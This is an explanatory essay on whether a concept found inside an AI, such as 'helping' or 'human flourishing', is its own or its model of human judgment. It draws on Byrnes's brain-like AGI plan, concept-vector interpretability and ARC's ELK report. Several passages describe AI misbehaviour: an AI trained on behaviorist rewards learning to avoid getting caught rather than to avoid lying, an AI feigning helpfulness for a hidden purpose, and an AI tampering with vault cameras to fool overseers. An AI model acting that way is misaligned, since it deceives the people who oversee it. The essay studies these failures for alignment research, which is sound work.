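# Whether a concept found inside an AI is its own or its model of human judgment

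## What does it mean to find a concept inside an AI and attach reward to it?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems with the motivations their designers intended. An AI that learns about the world forms internal states that stand for things in it, such as dogs, debts, or a stranger helping with a flat tyre. In one approach to alignment, designers let the system learn, look inside it for the state that stands for something good, such as helping, and then make that state count as desirable whenever the system decides what to do. The search is the weak point, because designers find the state by showing the system scenes of helping, and those scenes also trigger predictions about what a person would say of them. The designers may then reward the AI's model of human judgment instead of its concept of helping.

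AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described a version of this approach in 2023, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intelligent work that people can. Byrnes uses the example of "human flourishing" rather than helping, but the procedure is the same.

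### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an AI that runs learning algorithms similar to the ones a human brain uses within a single lifetime, leaving evolution aside. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a review of his year's work, he describes it as a kind of model-based RL that hasn't been invented yet, closer to the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than to the large language models of the 2020s. He guesses that language models will level off before they reach AGI, though he concedes that they haven't so far. He presents his research as planning for one contingency among several, and thinks the 2023 plan is probably irrelevant if AGI arrives by a very different route.

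The *world model* is the part of such an AI that learns to predict what happens, and it holds the AI's concepts. In Byrnes's account of the brain, this is more or less the work of the cortex, which produces thoughts, such as a remembered face or a plan for the afternoon. The *value function*, which he places roughly in the basal ganglia, rates each thought as it comes up. He calls this rating *valence*, a term from psychology. The system pursues plans with positive valence and drops those with negative valence.

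The value function learns its ratings from the *reward function*. In people, Byrnes argues, the reward function centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. In an AI, it is code that programmers write. Prediction alone does not give a system a goal. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the extreme case of MuZero, a game-playing program. If programmers made its reward function always return zero, it would produce random outputs forever.

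### Why programmers cannot name the concept in their code

A programmer who wants a system to win at Go can write the reward in one line, because the game's code already records who won. Rewarding sugar is nearly as easy, since the code can read a sensor that detects it. Human flourishing has no such record or sensor. If the system represents flourishing at all, it does so in its world model, as a pattern of activity that occurs when the system considers people flourishing. The world model starts as random numbers, which training adjusts to improve its predictions. Byrnes calls this *learning from scratch*, and he expects the resulting model to contain terabytes of numbers. No programmer put the flourishing pattern there, so it has no label, and a second copy trained from a different random start would presumably have it somewhere else.

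(Byrnes thinks the human cortex also learns largely from scratch. He expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to disagree. The plan needs only the claim about the AI.)

Besides having no label, the concept is probably a loose bundle of associations with no sharp boundary, and it keeps shifting as the system learns. So the designers have to find it from outside, by presenting scenes or words that should evoke it and recording what becomes active. This procedure is *evocation*, and the activity it identifies is the *located concept*.

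### From the moon to human flourishing

Byrnes introduces the plan with an example in which the person you most admire tells you that the moon is wonderful, and the remark affects you far more than such remarks usually do. You would spend more time looking at the moon. You might collect moon trading cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, and you would strongly oppose a villain who planned to blow the moon up. On Byrnes's account, one thing has changed in your brain, the valence of the concept "the moon", and this changes your behavior in all these ways because so many thoughts include the moon.

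To explain how it follows, he offers a simplified model. A thought is made of parts, and its valence is a weighted average of the valences of those parts:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here each v is the valence of one part of a thought, and each w reflects how much that part figures in the thought, which depends on what the thinker is attending to. A part that is absent from the thought adds nothing. The thought of a moon poster on a wall might have the parts "the moon", "poster hanging on the wall" and "white circle on a black background". To use invented numbers, if the moon has a valence of 10 and half the weight, and the other parts have a valence of 0, the thought has a valence of 5.

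The simple model falls short in the case of the villain. The thought "he is going to blow up the moon" also contains the moon, so a plain average would make the thought attractive. Byrnes suggests in a footnote that such a thought has two steps, the moon present and then the moon absent, and that its valence takes the opposite sign to the moon's own. He relates this loosely to temporal difference learning, a method in which a system learns from changes in its predictions of reward over time, and leaves the details open. Without some such mechanism, an AI that loved human flourishing could be drawn to the thought of that flourishing being destroyed.

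Byrnes thinks a smart person would notice that loving the moon makes little sense, but he doubts that noticing would be enough to make them stop, because deciding what to do consists largely of thinking a thought, registering its valence and moving on to another. If you keep asking someone why they want a thing, they eventually reach something that simply appeals to them. A strong enough valence on the moon would also shape the person's reflection on whether to keep loving it.

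For an AI the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the system until it has a basic understanding of the world and has met a great deal of human language. It must by then have some concept of human flourishing, since it needs one to understand people who use the phrase.
2. Play it YouTube videos, and record which internal activity occurs when a character says the words "human flourishing".
3. Edit the value function so that this activity carries a very high valence. Perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero.
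4. Let the system think, plan and act.

In step 3, the designers have to edit the concept's valence after the AI understands the concept but before it is both willing and able to resist. Byrnes hopes that training leaves a gap between those two points. Confining the AI, or starting it on prediction without letting it act, might widen the gap.

Setting the valence of everything else to zero also causes trouble. An all-knowing agent could recharge its battery because it had worked out that doing so serves human flourishing. A real agent can't work everything out from scratch each time, and Byrnes thinks it needs some valence directly on useful habits. He suggests letting the old valences decay gradually while the learning algorithm passes new valence from flourishing to whatever serves it. The habits would then have some appeal of their own, and the AI might one day favour them over flourishing.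 Byrnes doesn't rule this out, though he expects the habits to keep a lower valence than what they serve.

He is not firmly committed to his choice of target. He prefers "human flourishing" to coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer) because he can recognise flourishing in a concrete scene but has no idea what coherent extrapolated volition would look like. He also thinks the target should be a single concept in the world model, rather than a long definition that strings several together. He decided against "I am being corrigible (open to correction) and helpful" partly because videos show other people being helpful, never the AI itself.

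### Training a thought assessor instead

Byrnes has also described a variant that relies on labels and training. It uses *thought assessors*, which are learned functions that each score the current thought for one feature. By his account, the human brain has such functions, and one of them triggers salivation. In an AI, the programmers choose the features, such as "this thought involves me being helpful" or "this thought does not involve deceiving anyone".

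To train an assessor for human flourishing, people go through videos second by second and mark moments that are good examples of flourishing, moments when someone says the words "human flourishing", or both. The assessor learns to predict the marks from the AI's thoughts. Byrnes expects the assessor to end up linked most strongly to the world model's concept of flourishing, if there is one, and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. The programmers then freeze the assessor, deploy the AI, and reward it in proportion to how strongly each thought activates the assessor.

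In the 2023 plan the designers set the valence by hand, whereas in this variant they supply a reward and the value function learns the valence from it. A frozen assessor can stop matching its concept as the world model changes, so Byrnes allows that the AI may need to go back to labelled videos from time to time. Programmers who use several assessors also need a rule for combining their scores. If the scores were simply added, a plan could offset a disastrous score on honesty with an enormous one elsewhere, so Byrnes prefers diminishing returns on each score, or minimum thresholds.

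### How much Byrnes claims for the plan

Byrnes calls his plan "mediocre" in the title because he has no strong reason to expect it to succeed, though he also sees no strong reason why it must fail. He counts a future as good if it is much better than the present, even if it isn't the best one possible. If someone published a dangerous brain-like algorithm tomorrow, he would propose trying roughly this plan. He is more hopeful that developers could get near their intended goal than Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he reads as at least 90% confident that they would get nowhere near it.

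He is also unsure what would happen after the designers found the concept. Even if they located human flourishing perfectly, the AI might prevent people from changing, because changed people would match the concept less well. As the AI learns more, the associations that make up the concept may no longer fit together, and it will then settle on what it cares about in some way the designers don't control. He says the plan for this stage is "to just hope for the best".

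By the end of 2025 he was less enthusiastic about the plan. *My AGI safety research* discusses it alongside his other main idea, building something like human social instincts into the reward function, and finds "severe issues" with both that may have no solution. He dislikes that the 2023 plan seems to clash with continuous learning. The designers plant a desire once, then have to hope it is still a good one much later, after the AI has kept learning and discovered new options. It also unnerves him that no agent with such a motivation system has ever existed, and he says the whole thing feels like a "hacky mess".

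Byrnes's January 2026 revision of his series leaves the proposal essentially unchanged. It keeps the labelled videos, the frozen assessors and the recommendation of the 2023 plan as a short version. Byrnes calls himself mildly sceptical of that plan and says he goes back and forth. He sounds slightly less confident than before that designers could technically give an AI a positive valence on an abstract concept. He was once "pretty optimistic" about this and now finds it "pretty plausible". The surrounding argument has changed more. In announcing the revision, Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI at large in the world will settle into whatever thoughts and behaviour suit its reward function and surroundings, and that its early training will matter little. A valence that designers edit once, early on, looks vulnerable for the same reason. A reward that a thought assessor keeps supplying may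 hold up better, provided the assessor still tracks the right thing.

### How would anyone know it is the right concept?

In the FAQ of the 2023 plan, Byrnes asks how designers would know that they had found the right concept. The activity they recorded while a character said "human flourishing" might be the concept of human flourishing, or it might be the concept of a person saying those words, or of a person saying them in a YouTube video. He grants that the plan could fail this way. He answers that designers should examine a candidate concept further before they edit its valence, broadly through interpretability, the study of what the internal states of a trained network represent. They might look at when the neurons are active and what they connect to. He doesn't name a particular test or say what result would count as a pass. He adds that the AI must come to treat the real world as real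 and videos as not, which might take some training in a robot body.

The closest Byrnes comes to a method in his wider writing is comparing the AI's world model with a second one that people can read, such as Cyc, a large hand-built store of common-sense concepts. If parts of the two models have similar internal structure, they probably describe the same thing in the world. Byrnes is slightly encouraged by unsupervised machine translation, which matches up languages without paired examples. But at best he expects a fuzzy match, with some concepts in each model having no counterpart in the other.

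The 2026 revision adds a warning against relying too heavily on interpretability. Some entries in a world model may be impossible to describe, like the many unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson, and there would be millions of entries to study. The number is less of a worry for this plan, which depends on reading only one concept or a handful. Continued learning is a bigger worry, because a concept that passes inspection on the day of the edit may have drifted a year later, and a firm that pauses its AI to check again may fall behind one that doesn't. Byrnes still accepts interpretability as one component of a plan.

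The spoken words are probably the easiest false candidate to rule out. Researchers could play silent scenes of people living well and see whether the same activity recurs. If it did, they still would not know whether the activity represented flourishing itself or what an onlooker would call flourishing.

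## What could the search find besides helping itself?

When an AI watches a clip of a stranger changing a driver's flat tyre, its concept of helping may become active, but so will other things. The AI will register a person kneeling beside a wheel with a wrench and, if the driver says "thanks for helping", the word "helping". If it has learned to predict what people say, it will probably also predict that an onlooker would call this helping. A search that records everything that becomes active will record all of these together.

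### Six candidates for the located concept

The concept the search finds could be any of at least six things. For each, the table gives a scene that distinguishes it from the one below.

| Candidate | A scene that separates it from the candidate below |
|---|---|
| The spoken word "helping" | The stranger changes the tyre in silence. Nobody says the word, but the scene looks like helping. |
| A scene that looks like helping | A man kneels by a stranded car, takes off a wheel and leaves with it in his van. Most of the clip looks like helping, but a labeller who watches to the end says it isn't. |
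| The labeller's verdict | A mechanic changes the tyre for a fee. The labeller's instructions exclude paid work, so she marks "not helping". Most people would say that he helped. |
| What most people would say | The stranger fits a spare that he has secretly damaged. Anyone watching would call it helping, but the AI has seen earlier footage of him damaging it. |
| Somebody helping somebody | The AI watches one person help another and does nothing itself. |
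| The AI itself helping | |

The labeller's verdict and the popular verdict both count as judgment variables, and they agree on most clips. The helping variable is the activity that tracks whether somebody really is helping somebody. Other candidates include gratitude, smiling and roadsides, but designers can remove most of them by changing the scene. Judgment is harder to remove because, even if they replace the tyre with a lost child or the film with a cartoon, the onlooker's verdict still nearly always changes when the helping does.

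The damaged spare separates the two variables only because the AI knows more than the onlookers. If the AI also took the spare for a sound one, both variables would be active and the scene would not distinguish them. A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* made a version of this point, arguing that someone who can't tell a happy smile from a pained one can in practice care only about upturned lips.

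In the same exchange, Byrnes distinguished three failures. Designers might put a high valence on the wrong concept. The AI might follow its short-term preferences and get results that are poor by its long-term ones. Or it might have the preference the designers intended but act against it out of ignorance or confusion. The third failure includes an AI that wants to help but hands the driver a spare without knowing it is damaged. Learning about the damage would change what that AI does, whereas an AI that values the onlookers' verdict could know about the damage and hand over the spare anyway.

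### When the AI is the one helping

Designers may want an AI to value its own acts of helping, but the many videos of helping show only other people doing it. Byrnes uses the term *first-person problem* for the question of how to turn labelled examples of other people's conduct into a preference about the AI's own conduct.

Confusing what an AI values in its own behaviour with what it values in people's could be dangerous. Byrnes would be pleased to hear that an AI dislikes being deceptive, but if he heard that it dislikes people being deceptive, he would want someone to switch it off before it escaped and acted against them. Even an AI that valued people helping one another might do harm, for example by puncturing tyres to give strangers a chance to help.

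Byrnes doubts that an AI would notice its resemblance to Alice and conclude on its own that what is good in her is good in it too. It could think, without contradiction, that something is bad for Alice to do and good for itself to do. A person can approve of spiders eating flies, and even imagine being the spider, without wanting to eat a fly. He suspects that social instincts help people go from approving of what someone else does to wanting to do it themselves, as when a three-year-old sees a seven-year-old do something and at once wants to do it too. He wouldn't expect an AI to have those instincts unless somebody built them in.

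One could also doubt that the AI needs first-person preferences at all. Byrnes wants early AGIs to have them, even though he concedes that they lead people to compete for credit and avoid blame. His reason is that an AI that minds causing harm more than it minds harm happening should tend to do nothing when in doubt.

The direct way to find "I am helping" would be to record the AI's activity while it helps. But as Byrnes points out in the 2023 plan, designers would have to record it when it is being sincerely helpful, and an AI that helps for a hidden purpose of its own may behave exactly the same way. So "I am appearing to help" becomes active on the same occasions as "I am helping", much as the onlooker's verdict does in the videos.

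### Saying something dishonest and getting caught at it

Labelling the AI's own actions has another problem, which Byrnes illustrates with dishonesty. People can label a statement as a lie only if they recognize it as one, so every example of dishonesty they collect is also an example of the AI getting caught. The lies they miss end up among the examples of honesty.

Byrnes builds a larger argument on this in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), which concerns AIs trained on rewards that depend only on what is visible from outside, such as actions and their results. No monitor catches every lie, so such rewards discourage getting caught more consistently than they discourage lying. Byrnes expects the AI to end up motivated to avoid getting caught. It would then have two concepts: breaking a rule and getting away with it, which it likes, and breaking a rule and getting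 caught, which it dislikes.

Byrnes doesn't think setting traps would merge them. An AI punished for walking into a trap would learn that it had misjudged that particular opportunity. He compares this to buying a lousy scone, where the buyer concludes that this scone was lousy and still likes good scones.

Byrnes argues that learning algorithms already pick up exceptions when they lead to more reward. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. Byrnes is responding to the objection that learning should favour "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless I can get away with breaking them" because the first is a simpler motivation.

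Byrnes admits that his basic argument for scheming isn't airtight, and he doesn't think today's training on human feedback is powerful enough to produce the behaviour he fears. A search for the concept of dishonesty can fail under much weaker assumptions. If the designers' only examples are lies they caught, they have no example that separates lying from getting caught.

### Evocation as subtraction

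While the AI watches a clip, a great deal of its activity has nothing to do with helping. Some of it represents the fact that a video is playing. Researchers can remove this background by also showing scenes without the concept, averaging the activity over each set, and subtracting:

d = (average activity in scenes with the concept) − (average activity in scenes without it)

At any moment, the activity of a group of artificial neurons is a list of numbers, one per neuron. So d is also a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. To score a new thought, researchers multiply each neuron's activity by the matching number in d and add up the products. A high score means the thought resembles the scenes with the concept more than the scenes without it.

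Whatever occurs equally often in both sets cancels out. Everything else stays in d, in proportion to the difference in how often it occurs. Suppose someone says "helping" in 30% of the helping scenes and in 10% of the others. Then 0.20 of the activity for the spoken word remains in d. The arithmetic doesn't separate helping from the other things that differ between the two sets.

The result therefore depends as much on the scenes without the concept as on the scenes with it. If the scenes without helping are empty landscapes, the activity that represents people will remain after the subtraction, but if they show people driving past a stranded motorist, most of that activity will cancel out.

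### A thousand clips

An invented example shows how helping and judgment combine. Labellers watch 1,000 clips and mark 500 as helping. Someone really is helped in 480 of the marked clips. Someone is also helped in 20 of the unmarked clips, which the labellers may have missed because the help looked like rudeness. In this example, the AI knows the truth about every clip and also predicts every label correctly. Each variable is 1 when active and 0 otherwise.

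| Variable | Average over the 500 labelled "helping" | Average over the other 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 480/500 = 0.96 | 20/500 = 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Judgment | 500/500 = 1.00 | 0/500 = 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the two variables lie along separate directions h and j in the AI's activity, the subtraction gives

d = 0.92h + 1.00j

Assume also that h and j are at right angles and equally strong, each with length 1. A plan that helps and looks helpful then scores 1.92. A plan that only looks helpful scores 1.00, and one that helps but looks bad scores 0.92. A plan that does neither scores 0.

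The search has found a mixture in nearly equal parts, and checking it against the labels would not reveal this. Every clip that people labelled as helping scores at least 1.00 and every other clip scores at most 0.92, so a cut-off at 0.96 would match the labels on all 1,000 clips. If designers then rewarded the AI according to d, it would slightly prefer a plan that only looked helpful to one that helped but looked bad.

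More clips of the same kind would not change this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture. Sampling error might move the 0.92 by about 0.01 with 1,000 clips and by about 0.001 with 100,000.

The near tie between 0.92 and 1.00 depends on the two signals being equally strong. If the AI's activity for helping were twice as strong as its activity for judgment, the plan that helps but looks bad would score 3.68, because the strength counts once in d and again in the plan. The plan that only looks helpful would still score 1.00. If judgment were the stronger signal, the plan that only looks helpful would score higher. Designers don't know the strengths in advance, so they can't tell from the labels alone what mixture they have.

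### Concept vectors in image classifiers

Researchers have published several versions of this search, mostly for networks much simpler than a brain-like AGI. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the *concept activation vector* for image classifiers. To find a vector for stripes, they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, record the network's activity for each picture, and train a simple classifier to separate the two sets. The vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They sometimes use as few as 30 pictures of a concept.

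Training a classifier differs from subtracting averages because training finds whatever separates the sets best. On the thousand clips, the classifier could put all its weight on judgment, which predicts every label.

Kim and colleagues use their vectors to measure how much a concept contributes to a network's output, for example how much stripes contribute to recognizing zebras. They nudge the network's activity along the stripe vector and measure the fraction of zebra pictures for which the "zebra" output rises. Even a random set of pictures yields some vector. To filter out meaningless ones, they repeat the vector's training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep only vectors that give consistent results. A vector that mixed two concepts could easily pass this test, because each repetition would produce the same mixture.

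Kim and colleagues' own paper contains a mild case. They made a vector for "CEO" from photographs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties a CEO may wear. The vector was meant to represent CEOs, but the photographs also showed clothing. They suggest using such rankings to reveal biases in the example pictures, which works when a person can look at the top results and see what is wrong. It would work less well for judgment, since the top clips would all look like helping.

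Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, point out that researchers name a vector after the label on its examples, and so assume that the label fully describes what the vector encodes. A vector named "striped" may also encode "red". The paper calls this *entanglement*. A vector for one concept is entangled with a second concept if every example of the second concept scores higher along the vector than every non-example.

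By that definition, the vector from the thousand clips is entangled with judgment, since every clip that people judged to be helping outscores every clip that they didn't. Nicolson and colleagues require a concept vector to meet the same condition for its own concept, and d doesn't meet it for helping, because a fake act of helping scores 1.00 while a real but unrecognised one scores 0.92. Designers would name the vector "helping", but strictly it is a vector for judgment. This result shouldn't be given much weight, because it would reverse if the activity for helping were 5% stronger. Real classifiers also rarely separate their examples so cleanly, and the paper puts their typical accuracy at 80–95%.

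Nicolson and colleagues also applied their checks to a network that diagnoses skin cancer. Entangled concepts made its explanations uninterpretable, and the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a concept vector meant.

### Reading concepts in language models

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied a similar procedure, patterned on neuroimaging, to language models. They give a model a short text, ask it to consider the amount of some concept in that text, such as truthfulness, and record the activity just before the model answers. They then take the differences in activity between pairs of texts and use *principal component analysis* to find the direction along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough.

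The method needs no labels, which Zou and colleagues count as an advantage because it avoids the biases of human annotators. But it doesn't solve the problem of the thousand clips, where the labels were the judgments, because helping and judgment still occur together. If they were the only two things that varied, and were equally strong, principal component analysis would return a direction made of equal parts of each, and that direction would account for 96% of the variation. Asking the model a question may even tilt the direction toward judgment, since the model is about to give a verdict when the recording is made.

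Zou and colleagues' results on truthfulness are more encouraging. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model. Choosing answers by the models' ordinary output gave an average accuracy of 32%. Reading the internal direction for truthfulness gave 57% to 61%, depending on which of three sources supplied the example texts. A direction that represented only what most people believe should do badly on such questions, so this one probably represents something closer to the truth. But a direction that mixed truth with popular belief could still score about 60%. The agreement between the three sources doesn't rule this out, since all three might contain the same mixture.

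Zou and colleagues use a separate procedure for "functions", their term for things the model itself does, such as being honest. They give the model one prompt that requires the behaviour and a reference prompt that doesn't, then compare its activity as it replies to each. This gets closer to a first-person concept because the model is now the one acting. However, the prompts contain different instructions, so the difference in activity may partly represent having been told to be honest. A model playing an honest character might also produce much the same activity as an honest model, so the procedure doesn't resolve Byrnes's worry about sincerity.

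### Attempts to pull concepts apart

The basic method has changed little. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still presents Zou and colleagues' procedure as a foundational technique, with a labelled probe as an alternative to principal component analysis. In recent work on concept vectors, some researchers try to separate concepts that occur together.

Erogullari and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties both appear mostly on men. The usual method gives the two concepts similar vectors. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also adds facial hair. To separate the concepts, Erogullari and colleagues adjust the vectors after training, penalizing any pair that is not at right angles. They report that they can then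 insert one concept into a picture by itself, or suppress one with less effect on the concepts correlated with it.

This remedy needs separate examples of each concept. An annotator can see that a photograph shows a beard but no necktie. But the designers' examples of "someone is helped" come from people's judgments, and so would their examples of "people judge that someone is helped". The two sets would contain the same clips, so no penalty could correctly separate the two concepts. The remedy also assumes that the network stores different concepts as perpendicular vectors. Kim and colleagues consider it natural for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to have vectors that are far from perpendicular.

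Another approach is to choose the examples more carefully. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines image classifiers that rely on a misleading feature which happens to accompany the right answer. It recommends isolating that feature by taking all the examples from a single class, some with the feature and some without. Otherwise the vector points along a combination of the misleading feature and the real ones.

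For the thousand clips, the equivalent would be to use only the 500 that people labelled as helping, and subtract the 20 in which nobody was helped from the 480 in which somebody was. Judgment is active in all 500, so it would cancel and leave only helping. A larger set of scenes in which helping and judgment vary independently would also separate the two. But someone would first have to identify the 20 without relying on the labels, which mark them as helping.

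## How does the problem of human simulators and direct translators apply?

The difficulty of spotting mislabelled clips is one case of a more general problem, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows about events that people can't observe for themselves. Researchers call this the ELK problem, after *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment.

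### The SmartVault

The report's running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Its defences are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a *predictor*, which takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate some predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating. This is a form of model-based RL, so it resembles the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

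Some plans would lose the diamond but still produce a video that looks good. For example, the AI might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the swap or tampering into account, so that information is somewhere in its internal state even though it never appears on screen. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan could fool them all and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI.

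They consider adding a *reporter* instead, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases they can judge with confidence, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will keep answering truthfully in cases they can't judge.

### Two reporters with the same score

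To show how this hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows. The probabilities for each node depend on the nodes that point to it. The predictor fills in the nodes it has been given (the first part of the video and the actions), then works out probabilities for the rest, including the second part of the video.

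People have their own Bayes net, with different nodes from the predictor's. The predictor might have a node for each point in space that records what is there, while a person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's conclusions into the person's terms. For the diamond, it would search the points in space for the one that contains the diamond and set the person's node to match. A *human simulator* is a reporter that uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would believe, rather than what the person should believe given the predictor's conclusions.

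The table gives their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the robber | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber puts up a screen showing the diamond, then takes it | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

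The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, because people have to know the right answer. The human simulator makes no errors on them, since people supplied the answers and it copies people. The direct translator makes no errors either, since people are right in these cases. Ten million more cases of the same kind would leave the two tied. (A single confident mistake by a labeller would favour the simulator, but the report mostly assumes that there are none.)

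Evocation runs into the same tie, but while training might settle on one reporter or the other, subtraction returns both variables at once. If the labellers of the thousand clips had made no mistakes, helping and judgment would each have averaged 1 over the marked clips and 0 over the others, so the subtraction would have given d = 1.00h + 1.00j.

Christiano and colleagues describe the report's method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a conceivable case in which that training produces a bad reporter. One such case defeats the proposal, however unlikely it is. Byrnes holds a plan he calls mediocre to a much lower standard. A counterexample from the report therefore gives the designers in that plan something to check for, but doesn't show that their search would fail.

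### From a trained reporter to a located concept

In Byrnes's plan, the world model takes the place of the predictor, and whether somebody is being helped replaces whether the diamond is there. A direct translator would answer from the helping variable, while a human simulator's answers would match the judgment variable.

However, the reporter in ELK is a new component that training builds, and it may be large enough to contain an entire model of how people reason. Evocation only searches what the world model already holds, so the candidates exist before the designers start. This is an advantage when the designers run tests, because a search can't produce a better simulator in response to a new test, as training can.

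The drawback of a search is that it can't assemble a concept from scattered parts. A direct translator could combine thousands of nodes into "the diamond is in the room", while a search for a single pattern would find nothing. Byrnes expects the AI to have a concept of flourishing because it needs one to understand people who use the phrase. But this guarantees only that the AI has whatever it needs to predict what people say, and the judgment variable might be enough for that. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts events from alien principles of sociology, without referring to anyone's preferences or beliefs, and still predicts people's words well.

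Byrnes's thought assessor falls between the two cases. Programmers train it on human labels, as they would a reporter, but it answers only one question. A small assessor would have no room for a model of human reasoning of its own, but it could still use the one in the world model.

The ELK report gives little attention to that possibility, and its reporter usually has to build its own simulation of people. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor already has a good model of human behaviour, and that a reporter trained alongside it would almost inevitably reuse that model. They set this case aside because they think it is harder to prevent a reporter from modelling people by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had earlier described essentially the same problem, with more emphasis on the human overseer being part of the world the AI models.

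The neglected case is the main one for evocation, because the AI probably has a judgment variable before anyone starts looking for the concept of helping. The report comes closest to this situation in a remark that interpretability researchers looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one that represents "human thinks there is a diamond". Christiano and colleagues suggest that this neuron's relationships to other neurons might reveal what it represents. They don't pursue the point, because they regard a concept that sits in a single neuron as an easy case. They worry about a familiar concept that corresponds to some very complicated function of the network's internal activity.

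### Plain facts and values

ELK is also about simpler questions. Christiano and colleagues want correct answers only to questions that people already understand and whose answers would be obvious to anyone who knew what had happened. If an AI makes a strawberry from scratch, they want to be able to find out that it didn't come from a strawberry plant, but they don't need the AI to settle whether it counts as a strawberry.

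Helping has many borderline cases, such as the mechanic who charges a fee or a friend who lends money to a gambler. If the labellers called the loan helping but the located concept were inactive for it, the designers wouldn't know whether they had found the wrong concept or the AI had a different idea of what is good for gamblers. With the diamond, a disagreement like this would mean that somebody was wrong about where it was.

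Helping still depends on many plain facts, such as whether the spare is sound and whether the driver got home. Christiano and colleagues think that knowing facts like these may be enough to make powerful AI safe. In their sketch, a person uses a truthful reporter to ask simple questions about possible versions of herself tomorrow, such as whether she has eaten, and picks the version she would most trust to make the next choice. That version picks another in the same way, and so on. People still answer the hard questions about what is good, but they have time to become wiser first.

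Byrnes's designers can't postpone those questions in the same way, because they give the AI a value at the start. But they could first find plainer concepts, such as "this tyre is damaged", and use them to check a candidate for the concept of helping.

### Better training data

The most obvious way to break the tie between the two reporters is to collect data on which they differ. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and decides that all is well. A reporter that simulated this observer would give the same wrong answer.

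The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels but miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

People could improve the labels by using AI assistants to learn more about the world. But training could then find a reporter that simulates these better-informed people, and it would fail wherever the predictor had information that they lacked. Christiano and colleagues doubt that people could always close this gap with reasonable resources. Learning useful patterns through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, may take less computation than explaining them. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as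 it does.

These counterexamples are weaker against a concept found by searching the AI's world model. Training can replace a simulated observer with a better one whenever the data improve, but the search has to choose from what the world model contains. Designers could test a candidate concept on the scene with the damaged spare. If the candidate stayed inactive while the AI predicted that the onlookers would call the act helping, the candidate could not be the AI's prediction of their verdict.

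It might be somebody else's verdict, though. An AI trained on enough detective stories can probably predict what the man who damaged the spare would admit in private, or what the onlookers would say if they found out. Designers would have to exclude these predictions too. The verdict of people who know everything relevant would be especially hard to rule out, since it would nearly always match whether someone had actually helped.

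The most ambitious data remedy is to search for the Bayes net that best predicts the videos and have people adopt it as their own, so that they can label cases using everything it captures. But the best net may have no node for a diamond or a robber, in which case people could not answer the question. This objection applies fully to evocation. If the world model predicted events without any concept of helping, scenes of helping would still evoke something, and designers could find the judgment variable.

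### Penalties on the reporter

Christiano and colleagues also look for features that a human simulator should have and a direct translator shouldn't, so that training can penalise them.

Penalising complexity may favour the direct translator while the predictor is small, but it favours the human simulator once the predictor grows past some point. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size. The translator only has to specify how to find each human concept in the predictor, but that specification can keep growing as the predictor becomes larger and more alien.

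The report works through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The predictor models individual cells. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block, from which they infer moving and flickering objects. The translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so it grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores how the objects behave, so it gets shorter relative to the translator as the objects get larger.

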